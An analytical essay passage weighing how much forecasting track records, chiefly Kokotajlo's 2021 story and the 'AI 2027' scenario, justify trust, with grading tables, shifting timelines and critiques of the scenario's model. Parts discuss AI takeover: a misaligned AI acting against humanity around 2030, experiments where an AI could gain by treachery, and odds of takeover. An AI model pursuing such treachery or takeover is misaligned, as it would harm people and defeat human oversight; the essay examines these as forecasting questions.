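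People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. This is not very surprising, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark results and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil's timeline is long largely because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so a year of benchmark results can't settle their disagreement.

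### How long forecasting skill lasts

Good forecasters tend to stay good on ordinary questions about politics and economics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises the research as showing that superforecasters are rare but consistently beat the average of a crowd, while experts often forecast poorly in their own fields. This evidence covers fairly short horizons. In Tetlock's earlier research, political experts' accuracy fell as they predicted further ahead, and was close to chance by about five years.

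Superforecasters have not been consistently accurate about AI, and they have repeatedly underestimated its progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Superforecasters also underestimated progress in the 2022 tournament and in the 18 months to October 2026 that Todd examined.

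Readers can correct for a steady error like this. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic over the same 18 months. A reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. A reader could likewise move superforecasters' dates for AI earlier while still trusting their forecasts about elections. This stops working when forecasters notice and correct their own bias, as Steinhardt's researchers seem to have done, because the reader then adjusts for an error that is no longer there.

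There is very little evidence on predictions more than five years ahead. Kurzweil's 20-year predictions did much worse than his 10-year ones, but he is only one forecaster, and different volunteers scored the two sets. Arb's study shows that some people can make correct predictions 50 years ahead, but not that anyone could have identified those people in advance. Arb scored each writer's career as a whole and never tested whether early successes predicted later ones, which would have been hard with only three writers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the extension of track-record methods to long horizons "an open problem" and recommends regular tournaments on AI questions that resolve within six months to two years.

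Newcomers may soon be deciding how far to defer to AI systems as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that the best AI systems were about level with superforecasters on a standard set of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the main task now is to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions. An AI system can answer thousands of questions in the time a person needs for one, so it can build a long record quickly. But its answers can't be scored until the questions resolve, so its predictions about 2050 will take as long to check as a person's.

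The next large test is in 2030, when more of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. The institute also plans to check whether the people who forecast well up to 2025 still do five years later.

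## How one successful scenario became a reason for trust

Good predictions can lead people to give a thinker's views more weight, as has happened with Kokotajlo. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. In May 2022, when almost none of the story's predictions could be checked yet, he commented on the post by Jotto999 that he didn't have "much of a track record at all".

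Three years later, people were citing Kokotajlo's forecasting record. He had joined OpenAI, left in 2024 after a public split, and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In April 2025 it published a new scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers during 2027, and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. If its goals are wrong, it could act against humanity by about 2030. *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

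Alexander, who had helped with the writing and publicity, used the record much more openly on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *Introducing AI 2027* begins with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Alexander writes that prophets are usually proved wrong, and then says of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right." He immediately lists three mistakes as exceptions and adds that the team doesn't expect to be as lucky again. But his readers learn how well Kokotajlo did before they learn why superintelligence might arrive in 2028.

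### Thirty-five claims

The most systematic check of the 2021 story is Spicer (2025), *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. Spicer, who had also tried to automate the scoring of Asimov's predictions, listed everything in the sections for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction and scored it on the scale Arb had used for the science-fiction writers.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
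|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Leaving out the unclear claims, as Karnofsky did, raises Kokotajlo's score to 73%. Asimov scored 35% with unclear claims included and 44% without them, but he was looking an average of 36 years ahead, while Kokotajlo was looking no more than about three years ahead. Kokotajlo also meant the story as one way things might go, not as a list of predictions.

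Spicer spent about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. One of the hits that impressed him most was the prediction that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A reader noticed that Spicer had compared this with a model that used less than a tenth as many. The mark stood because another model, Grok-2, had used about 3 × 10²⁵.

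Kokotajlo went through the story in an interview with the magazine editor Clara Collier. Collier (2026) called his predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected companies to earn back the cost of training a model within about a year, and the US and China to fight over chip exports. He had also expected AI to improve by writing "notes to self" before answering, and by working in what he called bureaucracies, where one AI calls on another and a third checks the result. Developers now call the notes chains of thought and the bureaucracies agent frameworks.

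Kokotajlo predicted that AIs would reason by writing notes, but he expected the method to succeed later than it did. In the section for 2024, he wrote that it wouldn't work nearly as well as people hoped, because the AIs would get distracted and end up producing gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons in this way and was much better at mathematics than earlier models. Kokotajlo didn't make longer thinking the main source of progress until the section for 2025.

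He admitted that several of his predictions were wrong. He had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, including one built by a coalition of Mormons. He had thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He had also expected new factories to start easing the chip shortage in 2024. Spicer counted seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which three could make chips useful for AI and none could make the most advanced ones.

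Even for this scenario, some verdicts depend on who is grading. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Spicer ranked this among the scenario's three most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among the things that hadn't happened. A reader of the interview thought the propaganda prediction had come true, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems now shape what people believe, but Kokotajlo said he had probably just been wrong.

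### Famous because it came true

Few people would be reading a 2021 blog post about 2026 if its predictions had turned out badly. Suppose a hundred people had written such stories, each with a 2% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%, and that would be the one everybody cited. If only five people had written them, the chance would be about 10%.

The smaller number is probably closer to the truth. Kokotajlo told Collier that detailed stories about the future are quite rare, because they are bound to get a lot of the details wrong. According to Alexander, OpenAI also noticed the 2021 story and hired Kokotajlo about a year later, before most of it could have come true. Still, thousands of people were making looser predictions about AI at the time, and a blog post or interview from any of them that happened to be right could have become famous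 instead.

Nineteen correct claims are also much weaker evidence than nineteen independent successes. Kokotajlo explained that he had looked at how quickly models were growing and extended the trend. Bigger models, higher costs, more revenue and more excitement were all likely to follow if that trend continued. Suppose he gave each of the 26 clear claims a 70% chance and a sceptic gave each 50%. The 19 hits and seven misses would favour him by a factor of about 17 if the claims were independent, but by only 1.4 if they all came from a single guess about scale. The right figure is somewhere between, since nobody could have predicted from a guess about scale alone that models would reason in notes.

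*AI 2027* is a better test in one respect, because people were already paying attention when it came out, so it couldn't have been picked out afterwards for having done well.

### Marking the sequel

The first outside assessments were favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the delay "weeks, not months". But the scenario was less than five months old in August, and taking six months to cover five months of predictions is a pace of about 83%. At that pace, the scenario would be several months behind by 2027. The same article also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

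Kokotajlo's team graded its own predictions in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress on each measure with the scenario's pace, so 50% means the same advance took twice as long in reality.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
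| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall pace was about 65%, but the figure depended heavily on the choice of average. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the team didn't want one subject to dominate. Most of the scenario's descriptions, such as agents that impressed people but were unreliable, seemed to be on schedule. Some months later, in reply to a review by Second Thoughts, one of the authors said the leading company's valuation had caught up with the scenario.

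People outside the project have also checked the scenario's predictions. The *AI 2027 Tracker* has followed 53 of them for about a year and reports that the scenario's risks have tended to arrive before its capabilities. FutureSearch's assessment is more informative because its forecasters had initially disagreed with the team. In 2025 they studied the team's models, built their own versions and concluded that superhuman programming would take longer. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's details now seemed "scarily close" to reality and was revising the forecasts.

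The team graded the scenario again in August 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put its pace at 70% to 90%. The apparent improvement compares figures that measure somewhat different things, because the team had dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been disappointing. The section titled "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government pools the country's AI projects, had not come true. AI companies were also less secure than the scenario had predicted.

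The largest error was about public attention to AI, which a survey showed hadn't risen as predicted. The authors thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered if they had chosen a poor measure. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* objected that they mostly met people who were already interested in AI, and said he trusted the survey more than their impressions. One author agreed that readers who knew nothing else should trust the survey too, but suggested that the team might have left public attention out, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is reasonable for a forecast of AI progress, but leaving out the largest error after seeing the result would unfairly improve a judgement of how well the authors foresaw the world.

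In November one measure, AI's contribution to research, was ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, after being well behind it in both earlier gradings. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate covers one company and doesn't rule out a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At the low end, most of the five-month lead would probably disappear.

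### Whose dates, and from which month

Anyone who wanted to defer to Kokotajlo on timing also had to keep up with him.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 |
| September 2026 | Automated AI research | end of 2028 |
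| November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's researchers | 2027 |

The April 2026 figure is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The September figure is from *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), in which Kokotajlo told US senators that the chance was about 50%. Less than six weeks later, he and his colleagues all thought the same kind of AI would probably arrive in 2027.

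The dates moved later and then earlier, so nobody could have predicted each revision from the last, and Yudkowsky's criticism of Metaculus doesn't apply here. But the changes do show that the evidence constrained the estimate only loosely. Kokotajlo's colleagues also disagreed with him. In August, Halstead's middle estimate for the automated programmer was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of it coming after October 2070. The record people cite is Kokotajlo's, but the name on the scenario covers people whose estimates differed by more than two years.

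The year in the title causes more confusion. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but he thought it at least as likely to come in 2028 or later. Alexander described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. If there is no intelligence explosion in 2027, critics will call the scenario wrong, and the authors can fairly answer that they never gave that year better than even odds. They added a note about this to the scenario's page in November 2025.

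### The model behind the scenario

The pseudonymous critic titotal ignored Kokotajlo's reputation and attacked the mathematics. The model behind *AI 2027* extended a trend in the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, and allowed each doubling to come sooner than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then

total time for endless doublings = 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months

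A curve with doublings that speed up like this reaches infinity in 50 months whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation of the singularity had the same shape. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that doublings will speed up, and accurate predictions made in 2021 don't make that assumption true.

The authors have accepted much of this. They wrote in August 2026 that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, and that this can lead to vastly different dates. They had also published a graph with an error. In February, AI's progress on long programming tasks was at 104% of the pace expected from a central run of their model, but 66% of the pace expected from the line on the graph. Lifland said he had never fully trusted the old model, which put superhuman programming in December 2028. His own date was 2030, which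 he later thought looked better.

By August the team had added two more methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But the team had chosen the inputs, and admitted that it might have been biased towards its existing views. Then the newer model failed too, in the other direction. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which favoured early dates, it had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied three months later. A reader could sensibly trust Kokotajlo's judgement about what comes next in AI while giving little weight to the team's models.

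### From better AI to a takeover

Collier asked Kokotajlo how far the success of his 2021 scenario should make her trust him on *AI 2027*, parts of which she found implausible. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the new scenario covered fewer years but more technological change. The first scenario followed AI from predicting text to generating it, then to chains of thought, then to agents. The second depended on large teams of agents, AI that keeps learning while in use, new designs and an intelligence explosion.

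An old formula by the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of what three successes are worth. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after n successes in n attempts,

chance that the next m attempts all succeed = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After three correct transitions, the estimated chance that the next four will all be correct is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. This estimate is generous because it treats an intelligence explosion as no harder to foresee than chatbots. A commenter under *sorenj's Shortform* noted that events had so far covered only the part of *AI 2027* that was easy to predict, as its authors said themselves.

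Kokotajlo thought Collier's doubts about extraordinary claims relied too much on how strange the claims sounded. He argued that an economist who applied the same rule two centuries ago would have dismissed everything that followed. Collier replied that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution. She also admitted that the "crazy bullish futurists" had been doing better on AI than sensible moderates like her, and that this made her nervous.

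Their exchange was mostly about speed, while the fear is about what a powerful AI would do. These are separate parts of an estimate:

chance of a takeover by some date = chance that AI is powerful enough by then × chance that it takes over if it is

Kokotajlo's record bears almost entirely on the first part. In a debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Moving from Erdil's figure to 50% raises a reader's estimate of the chance of a takeover from 2% to 5% if they put the second part at 10%, and from 16% to 40% if they put it at 80%. The two men also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about whether the good behaviour of today's AIs is any guide to that.

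The 2021 story contains little that could settle this. It did predict that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would argue over the confusing results. Collier agreed that this had happened a lot in 2025, but predicting the argument doesn't show knowledge of who is right. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) and Lifland discussed what an AI would want, whether it could align its successors and whether it would kill people as separate questions, and none of them has a scored answer.

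The misses give some further reason for caution, because a takeover would depend partly on how governments and the public react, and both scenarios have been weakest on those reactions. Spicer thought the 2021 story's technical claims were generally more accurate than its claims about society, and *AI 2027* has done worst on public attention and the Chinese government. Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey also expected more public concern than there was.

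### The same rules for Yudkowsky

One could easily write a Garfinkel-style list about Kokotajlo. He wrongly predicted a Mormon internet, an easing of the chip shortage in 2024, fading excitement about AI that same year, agents trained on *Diplomacy*, assistants that play video games with their owners, and a popular LessWrong post written mostly by AI before the end of 2025. One could just as easily introduce Yudkowsky the way Alexander introduced Kokotajlo, by saying that he foresaw the importance of AI, its early arrival and its gold medal in mathematics, and then admitting in one sentence that he got some dates wrong.

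A fair reader would allow both men the same margin on dates. Kokotajlo expected chip controls in mid-2024, nearly three years after he wrote, but they came 14 months after he wrote, so he was off by a factor of about 2.4. Most people still give him credit for predicting them. Stretching Yudkowsky's forecasts by the same factor moves the date he gave in 2001 for superhuman AI from about 2009 to 2020, and the date he gave in 1999 for nanotechnology from 2010 to about 2025, and both forecasts still fail. So it isn't a double standard to mark Yudkowsky down for those two dates and credit Kokotajlo for predicting the chip controls.

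It would be a double standard to count only scored forecasts when Yudkowsky mentions his successes, and then cite "What 2026 Looks Like" as a track record. Kokotajlo's story gave years but no probabilities or resolution rules, and a sympathetic grader had to turn it into 35 claims, so it isn't a forecasting record by the strict definition. Kokotajlo himself has been fairly consistent, since he defended Yudkowsky for pointing in the right direction and asks for much the same kind of credit.

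Spicer and Garfinkel also collected the two records differently. Spicer tried to count every claim in three years of one story, including the wrong ones, whereas Garfinkel chose six examples from more than twenty years of writing. Without a similar count for Yudkowsky, a reader can say that Kokotajlo's story did well, but not how much better a forecaster he is than Yudkowsky.
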